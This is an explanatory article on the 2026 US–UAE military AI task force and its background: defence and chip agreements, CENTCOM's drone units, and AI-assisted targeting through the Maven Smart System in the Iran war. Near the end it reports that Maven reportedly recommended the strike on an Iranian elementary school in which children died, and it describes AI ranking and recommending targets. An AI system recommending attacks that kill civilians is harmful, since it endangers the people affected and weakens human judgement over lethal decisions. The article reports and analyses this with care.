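# The US–UAE military AI task force (Task Force Talon Synapse)

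## What was announced in July 2026, and by whom

On 28 July 2026 United States Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to set up Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint unit for military artificial intelligence (AI). In five short paragraphs, CENTCOM (2026) described a team of about 20 Americans and Emiratis with skills in AI, data and cybersecurity, working from Abu Dhabi. The team is to bring AI into intelligence support, the protection of critical infrastructure and the monitoring of regional security.

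CENTCOM expected a formal launch within weeks. Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, said in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* that the two governments still had to sign a memorandum of understanding. This is a written arrangement that is usually less binding than a treaty.

Nearly everything public about the unit comes from that release and from Hawkins. Most news reports reword the release, so several articles that agree may all have the same source.

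### The command and its task force

CENTCOM, which is based in Tampa, Florida, covers the Middle East, Central Asia and parts of South Asia, according to Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *CENTCOM goes all-in on AI with first bilateral UAE task force* (2026). It is a combatant command, a US military headquarters that runs operations. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) that the combatant commands fight the wars, while the armed services supply and train the people. CENTCOM therefore mostly uses technology that other parts of the US defence department have bought or built.

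The release is ambiguous about what the task force will do. Its first paragraph gives the purpose as speeding up the development of military AI applications, but its last describes the work as integrating them. Developing a large AI system takes many engineers and a lot of computing power, while integration means connecting existing software to the data, networks and daily routines of its users. Twenty specialists could do a fair amount of integration but not much development, so "integrating" is probably the better description of the unit's work. That is an inference from the headcount and CENTCOM's usual role, though DefenseScoop read the plan in much the same way and described a unit that would hand AI capabilities directly to military users.

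A task force is a military unit, often small and temporary, that commanders assemble for one purpose. "Bilateral" means that two countries staff it. Talon Synapse would be very small next to the forces around it. DefenseScoop reported that nearly 5,000 American service members were in the UAE at the time of the announcement, and CENTCOM said in a statement reported by Israel National News that more than 50,000 were in the Middle East as a whole. Any effect the team has will have to come through software that other units adopt.

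### What "military AI" covers

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in a satellite image, translating an intercepted message, or spotting an intruder on a computer network. The term covers everything from office tools to weapons, and much confusion about projects like this one comes from failing to distinguish between them.

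Decision support, towards one end of the range, is software that sorts, ranks or summarises information for a person who then decides. *TII spinout TACTICA AI brings Agentic AI to mission-critical ops*, from Middle East AI News, describes an Emirati example. The platform merges satellite and map data, video feeds, sensor readings and historical records into one picture, a process known as data fusion, and keeps a human in the loop.

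The most autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Many other systems move by themselves but don't choose targets. *SIRBAI launches Middle East's first AI drone swarm platform at UMEX 2026* (Alzaabi, 2026) describes an Abu Dhabi company whose drones coordinate with one another on missions such as surveillance while an operator oversees them. Autonomous navigation raises different questions from autonomous targeting. Neither Emirati product has any known link to Talon Synapse.

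The task force's three stated jobs all seem to be decision support, but CENTCOM did not say so, and it did not rule out weapons. Decision-support software can also be closely involved in a strike. A program that ranks intelligence reports may end up ranking targets, and an operator protecting a power station from missiles may have only seconds to accept or reject the software's recommendation. Hawkins told DefenseScoop that new AI tools would help keep CENTCOM a "lethal fighting force".

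### Cooper and Tahnoon

The release names two people. One is Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, who was deputy commander before he succeeded General Michael Kurilla in August 2025 (The Maritime Executive, *Navy Officer Takes the Helm at Central Command*, 2025). Baldor (2025) noted in *Trump names nominees to take over Middle East, Africa commands* that Cooper would be only the second Navy officer to hold the post. He was still in command on 25 October 2026, when he flew over the Strait of Hormuz to watch commercial shipping (Seapower Magazine, *CENTCOM Commander Visits Strait of Hormuz during Milestone Week*, 2026).

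Cooper had set up a small, specialised team near the Gulf before. His official U.S. Navy biography, *Admiral Brad Cooper*, lists a master's degree in strategic intelligence and a command in Bahrain, where he led American naval forces in the region. During that posting he created the Navy's first task force for unmanned systems and AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *Brad Cooper (admiral)*.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan has been the UAE's national security adviser since 2016. He is a brother of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and became Deputy Ruler of the emirate of Abu Dhabi in March 2023. According to *Profile* (2023) in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, he reported directly to the chairman of the Supreme Council for National Security as adviser and also chaired First Abu Dhabi Bank.

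His AI posts are at least as relevant here. He chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company in which Microsoft holds a minority stake, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). He chairs the council that develops Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* announced the council's founding. These posts support Mohammed Soliman's description of him in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington* (2025) as "a central figure in its tech and security landscape".

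The Emirati who discussed the unit with Cooper also chairs G42 and MGX, companies that build and finance the kind of technology the unit would use. No official has tied either company to Talon Synapse, but CENTCOM has not named any suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies stand to gain from it.

### Where the idea came from

CENTCOM said that Cooper and Tahnoon discussed the possibility of forming the task force in 2025, and that CENTCOM met AI industry leaders and Emirati defence officials on a trip to the region in June 2026. It did not say in which month Cooper and Tahnoon talked, so Cooper may have been either commander or still deputy at the time.

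American and Emirati officials were discussing military AI before Cooper took command. On 3 and 4 February 2025, Kurilla visited the UAE and met Tahnoon and the Emirati chief of staff, Lieutenant General Issa Al Mazrouei. CENTCOM (2025) listed artificial intelligence among the subjects they discussed, as part of a shared interest in defence innovation. Tahnoon visited the White House the next month, and the talks there also covered AI, according to Cristina Stassis's report on the task force for Military Times. Neither account of these meetings mentions a joint unit, but they make it easier to believe Hawkins, who told DefenseScoop that senior military leaders on both sides had "long envisioned" the initiative. He gave no date or document to support this.

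It is less clear who proposed the task force. The National reported, citing CENTCOM, that Tahnoon raised the idea, but CENTCOM's published release says only that he and Cooper discussed it. The newspaper may have had a separate briefing, but it seems more likely that it paraphrased loosely, because the Emirati embassy in Washington, which had good reason to credit Tahnoon, also mentioned only a conversation between the two men. Tahnoon may well have raised the idea, but the public record doesn't establish that he did.

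Accounts of the June trip also differ. CENTCOM said that its personnel met industry leaders and Emirati officials in "the region". It did not say that the meetings were joint, that they took place in the UAE, or that they dealt with the task force. The National reports that the industry leaders met the Emirati officials to discuss details of the plan. DefenseScoop reports only that the idea came up again during the trip. It is reasonable to guess that the talks contributed to the July announcement, since CENTCOM mentioned them in it. The companies involved and their home countries are unknown.

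### What CENTCOM left out

The release is thin even by the standards of military press offices. Several things that anyone assessing the unit would want are missing:

- CENTCOM gave no budget and did not say which government would pay.
- It named no commander. Nor did it say whether an American or an Emirati would lead, how the two countries would divide the 20 or so posts, or whether the staff would be soldiers, civil servants or contractors.
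- It named no companies, although it had met some in June, and no AI models or products.
- It did not identify the computer networks the team would use, which largely determine what classified material the staff could see.
- It cited no legal basis. The two governments had reached wider agreements on defence and on AI in 2025, and the release refers to neither.
- It set no measure of success: no number of tools to deliver, no deadline after the launch, no result by which anyone could call the project a failure.

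Some of these omissions were ordinary caution. The United States was at war with Iran at the time, and a description of the unit's networks would have helped Iranian hackers. The unit may not have had a commander or a budget while the memorandum was unsigned. The missing measure of success is harder to explain by secrecy, because CENTCOM could have promised, for example, to give troops a working tool within a year without revealing much to an enemy.

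### The Emirati side

No statement by the Emirati government in Abu Dhabi has come to light in English or Arabic, whether from the defence ministry, the state news agency WAM or Tahnoon. The closest thing to one is a page on the website UAE Preferred. According to the site, the Emirati embassy in Washington runs it to promote economic ties with the United States.

UAE Preferred's *US and UAE Launch First Bilateral AI Task Force* reproduces the CENTCOM release in full under a short introduction by the embassy. The introduction describes a joint announcement by the UAE and CENTCOM, whereas in the release CENTCOM makes the announcement alone. It also changes CENTCOM's "first" bilateral task force of the kind to the "world's first" and says the unit shows that Washington regards the UAE as a trusted partner in military AI. This is useful evidence of what the Emirati government wants Americans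 to take from the project, and it confirms that the embassy endorses the announcement. The introduction adds no facts about the unit, such as an Emirati commander, the ministry in charge, or any contribution of money, data or equipment, and Cooper is the only person quoted.

In the Emirati press, Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit* relies on CENTCOM to describe the unit's tasks and likewise quotes Cooper but no Emirati official. The Emirati government may have preferred to let the Americans speak first because the memorandum was unsigned and Iran was already striking targets in the UAE, or the project may have mattered more to CENTCOM than to Abu Dhabi. Tahnoon's personal part in the talks counts against the second explanation, but he has not spoken publicly about the unit, and CENTCOM has not said which Emirati ministry or service would supply the Emirati half of the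 team.

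## How US and Emirati defence and AI ties grew, 1994 to early 2026

When CENTCOM announced Talon Synapse, American forces had been working from Emirati bases under a formal agreement for 32 years, but the two governments had been signing statements about AI for less than two years. Defence officials mostly dealt with bases, exercises and arms sales, while AI talks were mostly about chips, data centres and investment. Most of the resulting agreements committed the two countries to things other than preparing for the task force.

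### Bases and troops

In 1994, as military ties grew after the 1990 Gulf War, the United States and the UAE signed a defence cooperation agreement. According to the UAE Embassy, it covered joint training, the transfer of advanced weapons and the storage of American equipment in the UAE for use in a crisis. The agreement also let American forces use Emirati bases, especially Al Dhafra, a large air base outside the city of Abu Dhabi. *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, a report for the US Congress (Katzman, 2015), said about 5,000 Americans were stationed in the country under the agreement.

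The governments signed an updated version of the 1994 agreement on 8 May 2017. It kept many of the original provisions and widened the areas of cooperation, according to the Defense News commentary *The US and UAE forge a new path on defense* (2017). The Pentagon said the agreement set "the magnitude and conditions" of the American presence, but its spokesman did not elaborate, Reuters reported in Ahram Online's *US, UAE strike new defense accord*. Tahnoon and his American counterpart, John Bolton, announced in the White House's *Joint Statement from U.S. National Security Advisor Ambassador John Bolton* (2019) that the agreement had taken effect. So Tahnoon was a main contact for Washington on defence years before he took up his current AI posts.

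The agreement lasts 15 years and is not a mutual defence treaty, according to the January edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). The United States therefore has no treaty duty to defend the UAE. Emirati officials reportedly pressed for such a treaty in 2022, after the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked Emirati territory. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still thought the UAE might ask President Trump for a formal pledge. The UAE therefore has a reason to welcome arrangements that keep Americans working in its capital, though no Emirati official has given this as a motive for the task force.

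Troop figures differ partly because they cover different areas and dates. The Congressional Research Service reported about 3,500 Americans at Al Dhafra alone, citing a State Department fact sheet from January 2025. DefenseScoop reported nearly 5,000 across the whole country in wartime in July 2026, which is the better guide to the current presence. Reinforcements, staff at other bases, or both could explain the difference.

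The number may fall again. Mark Cancian of CSIS expects some reduction in American forces across the region if the war with Iran ends in a ceasefire, according to *How the Iran war is reshaping the US military presence* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. A team of 20 would be very small compared with such a cut.

Decades of joint training and shared equipment probably matter more to an AI team than the number of troops. Software that merges data from two armed forces is much easier to build if both use compatible aircraft, radios and procedures. The Emirati air force flies nearly 80 American-made F-16 fighters, and its pilots regularly train with American pilots at Al Dhafra, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Joint Military Training*. In October 2025 Emirati troops went to Fort Polk, Louisiana, for what the embassy called the largest joint training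 event the United States had ever held with a partner from CENTCOM's region. The embassy does not describe any of this as involving AI, but the shared training and equipment would spare a joint team some groundwork.

### Major Defense Partner status

On 23 September 2024 President Biden received Sheikh Mohamed in Washington and named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. Congress had created the status, and only India had held it before. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) said the status would allow "unprecedented cooperation" through joint training, exercises and collaboration among the American, Emirati and Indian armed forces, but attached no programme, budget or deadline to it. The status had its clearest practical effect almost two years later, when the Commerce Department cited it as a reason for easing export rules on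 the UAE.

According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*, President Trump recognised the UAE as a Major Security Partner in 2021, and the two governments began work on a "Major Defense Partnership" in 2025. The partnership is a plan for cooperation that both governments still had to work out, and is separate from the similarly named status of Major Defense Partner, which the United States grants.

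On the day of the 2024 visit, Tahnoon and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also endorsed principles on AI. The White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers safety standards, regulation, research ethics, training for researchers, clean energy and help for developing countries. Sullivan and Tahnoon promised a memorandum of understanding on AI between the two governments, separate from the one CENTCOM needed for its task force in 2026.

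One of Sullivan and Tahnoon's aims was closer work on cybersecurity, partly to make critical infrastructure more resilient. Talon Synapse has a similar purpose, but many technology agreements include this kind of language, and Sullivan and Tahnoon did not mention the armed forces. In September 2024 the two countries had separate military and AI partnerships and had not announced any plan to combine them.

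### The letter of intent of May 2025

On 19 May 2025 the Emirati defence ministry announced a letter of intent on the Major Defense Partnership, signed by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, and Mohammed Al Mazrouei, the Emirati minister of state for defence affairs. Such letters are usually not binding. This one committed the two ministries to draw up a "structured road map" for military cooperation, according to The National's *UAE Defence Ministry signs military partnership with US*. The ministries wanted their forces to be readier for combat, to operate together better and to cooperate more on innovation.

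The ministry announced two practical projects alongside the letter:

- The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, would work with the Tawazun Council, which buys equipment for the Emirati military and security services. The Emirati ministry expected joint research and development, as well as industrial and investment partnerships.
- The UAE would join a programme that pairs foreign militaries with the National Guard of an American state. Its partner would be Texas, and the subjects would include air and missile defence, cybersecurity, disaster response and operational planning.

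This agreement looks more like a forerunner of Talon Synapse than any other before 2026. It brought together US and Emirati officials responsible for getting new technology to soldiers, and its cybersecurity work overlaps with the skills CENTCOM later wanted for its team.

The Defense Innovation Unit, however, does not belong to CENTCOM, and an office that helps to develop and buy equipment does very different work from a team working on live intelligence. The National did not list AI among the subjects of either project. The letter shows that the two defence ministries wanted to work together on new technology, but not that they had a joint AI unit in mind.

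### A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi

Three days before the ministry announced the letter, the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during Trump's tour of the Gulf. Under this framework, the United States would help the UAE obtain advanced technology, and both sides would protect it. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the partnership included a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt site. The governments also promised to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

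Developers measure AI data centres by their electricity use, because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the average consumption of about 800,000 American homes. The full 5 gigawatts is nearly as much as the four reactors at Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear power plant, can generate.

Construction is much less advanced than these numbers suggest. The first stage is 200 megawatts (0.2 gigawatts), and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says it should be ready in 2026. Iranian strikes have since damaged data-centre facilities in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, one of the site's intended users, had not signed a lease there by the end of September 2026, according to the September edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026).

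The announcement described the data centre as a commercial project to meet regional demand for computing and did not mention the armed forces. Talon Synapse would hardly need the centre, because a team of 20 could manage with a very small fraction of a gigawatt and would probably do its classified work on military networks. The partnership may have helped the task force by building trust between the two governments, but there is no sign that it supplied the team's computers.

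### Chips allowed, licensed and delivered

The most quoted figure from May 2025 is an allowance of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most developers use to train and run large AI models. A current chip such as the GB300 needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. At that rate, 500,000 chips would use about a gigawatt, so one year's allowance would fill the planned data centre.

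The figure of 500,000 chips a year is best treated as a reported ceiling, because it is not clear that anyone finally agreed to it. In the summary of its January report, the Congressional Research Service stated that the two governments had announced Emirati plans to buy that many each year from 2025 to 2027, but in the body it cited a press account in which the Trump administration was still weighing whether to allow the purchases. A fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, described a preliminary agreement. The UAE Embassy's published version of the 16 May announcement contains no chip number.

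An export licence is firmer evidence, though it only permits a sale. In September 2025, Microsoft received licences to send the UAE computing power equal to 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model. Microsoft said it planned to use GB300 chips for this, and that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under earlier licences.

Two later accounts muddled these figures. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* reported the 60,400 A100 equivalents as 60,400 GB300s. One GB300 processor does roughly eight times the arithmetic of an A100, so the number of new chips is probably nearer 7,500. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the September licences covered the equivalent of more than 80,000 chips, apparently adding the old and new amounts, which total 81,900.

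G42 had to wait until 19 November 2025 for US approval of its chip purchases. The US government authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the decision for Bloomberg that day, and Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, gives the same date. AGSI dated the approval to October and called it a first shipment, but the department had only approved purchases, and chips may not have shipped by then.

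By the same rough conversion, G42's 35,000 chips would equal about 280,000 A100s, more than four times what Microsoft's new licences allowed. But those 35,000 chips would be only 7% of the reported allowance for one year, and about a third of G42's share of it.

Much less is public about deliveries. In November 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected the company's new chips to arrive "in a matter of months", MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy. The embassy didn't give the batch's size or buyer. Microsoft already had Nvidia hardware in the country, so Al Otaiba presumably meant the first batch under the new partnership. Microsoft's older stock is the only delivery with a public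 figure, and it would be equivalent to fewer than 3,000 GB300s.

### Promises to protect American technology

American officials worried that Chinese companies could use chips sold to the UAE, either through resale or through remote access to an Emirati data centre. The UAE promised in May 2025 to prevent this, and the Commerce Department approved G42's purchases on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Pietsch reported. The department's export-control bureau was to check G42's compliance.

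When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies also accepted binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and the responsible use of AI, after consulting both governments. G42 is also testing a monitoring system that is supposed to show American officials, in real time, who is using its American chips. According to the UAE Embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every job on the cluster.

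The system would supervise G42 unusually closely if it works as the embassy describes, but the embassy offers no independent test results. G42 is also building the system itself, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised it but called it a "voluntary framework".

The safeguards are meant to keep chips and computing power away from unauthorised users. They do not determine which American intelligence an Emirati officer may see or which military software an Emirati engineer may copy. A good record on chips might make American officials more willing to share intelligence and software, but the Pentagon would still have to decide what to share under its own rules.

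In March 2026 the AI working group held what AGSI called its first interagency meeting, about ten months after the governments promised to create the group. The meeting covered security, governance and licensing rules for American AI chips, and Pentagon representatives took part. AGSI wrote that their presence "revealed the military track" developing alongside the commercial partnership.

The Pentagon officials' attendance is weak evidence of military planning. The Pentagon routinely helps review American export licences for sensitive goods, so its staff would have had good reason to attend a meeting on chip licensing even if nobody was planning a military project. AGSI does not report that anyone there discussed a joint unit. Still, defence officials from Washington were present when the two governments talked about AI, and some may have carried ideas from one set of talks to the other.

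### Anduril and EDGE

Companies went further than governments towards joint work on military AI. In November 2025 Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons and military software, formed a joint venture with EDGE, the UAE's state arms group. They planned to design and produce AI-powered drones at a new plant in Abu Dhabi, starting with a model called Omen, according to the OECD's *US-UAE Joint Venture to Develop AI-Powered Autonomous Military Drones*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed the venture in its database of AI incidents and hazards as a possible future hazard because autonomous weapons could cause injuries or violate rights. It labels its summary as AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution.

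If the plan goes ahead, Americans and Emiratis will build military AI together in the city where Talon Synapse is based. US law controls the export of military technology, so an American company would need its government's permission to do this. The venture is therefore some evidence that Washington was prepared to let the UAE help develop military AI, not only buy the finished product.

Anduril and EDGE's plan to make and sell drones is weaker evidence about the task force, because the task force's stated jobs are different. A drone plant and a software team could work together, for instance if the team used video from Omen drones, but that is speculation.

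### How much of this is hindsight

AGSI and the UAE Embassy both present the task force as the natural result of earlier agreements. AGSI calls the AI Acceleration Partnership the "cornerstone" of AI cooperation between the two countries and describes a steady expansion from commercial technology into defence. The embassy includes Talon Synapse on its page about the partnership, alongside the data centre and the chips. Both wrote after July 2026, already knowing the outcome, and the embassy has an interest in presenting each new agreement as a result of the last one's success.

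The Congressional Research Service updated its report on the UAE on 20 January 2026, six months before CENTCOM's announcement, and its analysts knew about nearly all the agreements described here. The report covered AI in a section on chips, investment and China, and defence in a separate section on troops, arms sales, missile defence and the possible security pledge. It did not suggest that a joint military AI unit was coming. The analysts may have missed the signs, but it is more likely that there was little to notice.

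Saudi Arabia, which is also in CENTCOM's region, received permission to buy the same number of chips as the UAE on the same day. CENTCOM called Talon Synapse the first bilateral task force of its kind, so Saudi Arabia had no similar unit by July 2026 despite that permission. India, a Major Defense Partner, had no such unit either, but CENTCOM is not responsible for India and would not have set one up.

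Records from the time also show that military officials in both countries were interested in new technology before Cooper and Tahnoon discussed a task force, which AGSI says they did in September 2025. Kurilla had discussed AI with Tahnoon that February, and there was already a plan to link the Defense Innovation Unit with the Tawazun Council. Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, also chaired its leading AI company and had dealt with Washington on defence since at least 2019. His roles and contacts probably do more to explain why CENTCOM found a partner in Abu Dhabi than the number of chips the UAE was allowed to buy.

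## How Central Command came to use AI in its operations, 2021 to 2026

Before Talon Synapse, Cooper had started three technology task forces for the region, one as the Navy's commander there and two as head of CENTCOM. Their best-known work involved drones. CENTCOM wants the team in Abu Dhabi to work on software that helps people interpret intelligence. Its experience with such software comes largely from the Maven Smart System, which helped it choose targets in Iran in 2026. Commanders credit Maven with making American forces much faster. People involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry say Maven also recommended an attack on a school.

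### Task Force 59

Cooper's naval command in Bahrain launched Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring uncrewed vessels, sensors and AI into the fleet's everyday work. According to AGSI, the unit tests new equipment, connects it to the Navy's existing systems and puts it into service, working from hubs in Bahrain and Jordan. Its main job at first was to monitor the region's waters. Aerial, surface and underwater drones sent back data in real time, which gave commanders a fuller picture of what was moving there.

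By the summer of 2026 CENTCOM was using its uncrewed boats for rescue and attack as well as surveillance. On 8 June one of them, a 24-foot Corsair, helped rescue two crew members of an Army Apache helicopter that had come down off Oman. A month later CENTCOM sent three Corsairs against Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas, where they damaged a submarine and some ship-maintenance facilities. AGSI describes this as the first reported American combat use of one-way surface drones, which do not return from an attack.

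The unit took almost five years to get from its launch to combat, probably in part because it is a small team that had to wait for industry to develop the products it adopts. Saronic, the Texas company that makes the Corsair, unveiled the boat only in October 2024 and won a $392 million Navy contract for it in late 2025.

### Sixty days to the troops

In September 2025, a month after Cooper took over CENTCOM, the command created the Rapid Employment Joint Task Force. Joy Shanaberger, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, leads it, and her stated goal was to get new combat-ready equipment to troops within 60 days. The task force brings together specialists in purchasing, logistics, data and information systems, according to SOFX's *CENTCOM's New Task Force Accelerates Delivery of Advanced Tech to Combat Units* (2025). It covers what CENTCOM calls capability, software and "tech diplomacy". The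 last presumably means working on technology with partner governments.

Task Force Scorpion Strike came next, on 3 December 2025, and belongs to the "capability" part of Shanaberger's programme. Its purpose was to give American forces in the Middle East their first squadron of one-way attack drones, which fly into a target and explode. Special operations staff led the effort and had already formed the squadron when CENTCOM announced it, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). The release does not give the number of personnel or drones.

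The squadron flies the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, which American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136. American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). That was 87 days after the announcement, so Shanaberger's 60-day goal looks ambitious but plausible, at least for a cheap drone based on a proven design.

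In its release, CENTCOM said that LUCAS drones were "designed to operate autonomously" but did not explain whether a drone can choose its own target or only fly itself to one a person has chosen.

### What Talon Synapse takes from these units

Talon Synapse appears to combine Shanaberger's two other areas, software and tech diplomacy. It also follows a pattern Cooper has used since 2021: put a few specialists close to the people who will use the technology, use products that companies have largely finished, and promise quick delivery. This is an inference from similarities between the units, and CENTCOM has not described Talon Synapse as a copy of any of them.

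The differences may matter more. The earlier task forces were American units, while Emiratis will hold some posts in Abu Dhabi. Task Force 59 and Scorpion Strike also worked with hardware, and a partner can watch or even operate a drone boat without seeing many secrets. Software for interpreting intelligence is of little use without the intelligence itself. The joint team will therefore need permission to share data before it can do much, which was hardly a problem for a purely American drone squadron.

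Talon Synapse's results will also be harder to see. Simkins could report the first LUCAS attack on the day it happened because the military confirmed it, and outsiders can photograph the wreckage and damage from a drone strike. If Talon Synapse helps an analyst notice a threat ten minutes earlier, nobody outside the two armed forces is likely to know unless an official says so.

### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a pilot with Palantir, Google and other technology companies. The companies built computer vision software to find people and objects in satellite and drone footage, because there was more footage than analysts could watch. The military has since used Maven's tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

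The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the system, which brings many military data sources together and gives users AI tools to analyse them. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the system a permanent programme with its own funding by the end of the fiscal year.

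The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That probably saves time and money, but it may also leave fewer independent systems for catching Maven's errors.

The system's growth depends on secure computers. Mazol said that the Pentagon could not use commercial data centres to train an AI model on classified data, and he wanted government-owned computing power in the regions that matter most to the military. This is another reason to doubt that the commercial data centre in Abu Dhabi has much to do with Talon Synapse. CENTCOM has not said whether the joint team will use Maven.

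### From a sensor to a strike

Getting from raw data to an attack takes roughly six steps. Maven helps with the first four, and people are supposed to do the last two.

1. Satellites, drones, radars and infrared sensors collect images and signals. Toh and Ayoub add phone locations and social media posts to the list of Maven's sources.
2. Detection software searches the images for things it has learned to recognise, such as a missile launcher. Programs of this kind usually give each find a score that shows how closely it matches the examples used in training.
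3. The system fuses the data on each place or object. A launcher in a satellite image, a radio signal from the same spot and an old database entry that calls the site a base become one record.
4. The software ranks the results and recommends targets.
5. An analyst reviews each recommendation, ideally against evidence that the software did not use. Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm may also check it.
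6. A commander decides whether to attack, when, and with which weapon.

During Epic Fury, AI systems combined hundreds of intelligence sources in this way, according to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November 2026 Washington Institute paper by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. She wrote that Anthropic's language model Claude provided "an additional reasoning layer" inside Maven, and that Anduril's Lattice combined sensor data.

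The review matters even when the software is good. Suppose a program examines 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 95% of the military buildings and wrongly flags only 2% of the civilian ones. Because civilian buildings are so much more common, it will flag 198 of them and 95 military ones, so about two thirds of its alerts will be wrong. Combining several sources can remove many of these false alarms, but only if the sources are independent. An outdated database entry will mislead both the software and the analyst if both rely on it.

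### Speed in Operation Epic Fury

Cooper has praised the military's AI tools repeatedly since the war began. In March 2026 he said that AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, as The Washington Institute recounts. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he described meeting teams who used AI "every single day" to get through large amounts of information, according to *US Military Uses AI in Iran Operations, Highlights Human Oversight* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS.

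Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to an aircraft's cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This use has received less attention than targeting, but it is closer to the stated work of Talon Synapse. Like pilots, power station operators need to be warned of an incoming missile in time to act.

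The most quoted figures are for targets struck. American forces hit 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, partly with the help of AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total for the first month, but the officials' figure of 38 days is better.

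Outsiders can't check most of this. Satellite images can confirm that a particular building was hit, but not that the total was 13,000. The total also depends on whether the military counts a base with ten buildings as one target or ten. Cooper and Conley did not publish the measurements behind their claims about speed. There is also no public estimate of how many targets the military would have hit without AI. The military had plenty of aircraft and missiles in the region, and planners normally prepare many of a war's first targets well in advance.

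The pace alone does not prove that reviewers were careless. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, which 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have reviewed at an hour per target. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 125 analysts. CENTCOM could have found that many, but these figures don't show whether it gave them enough time or the right information.

The benefit of this speed is also in doubt. Cooper said that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". At the conference where he praised Maven, Stanley conceded that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last and was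 much better at using data for tactics than for keeping a long campaign supplied.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. A UN fact-finding mission arrived at the same numbers. It concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some early reports gave higher tolls, including at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

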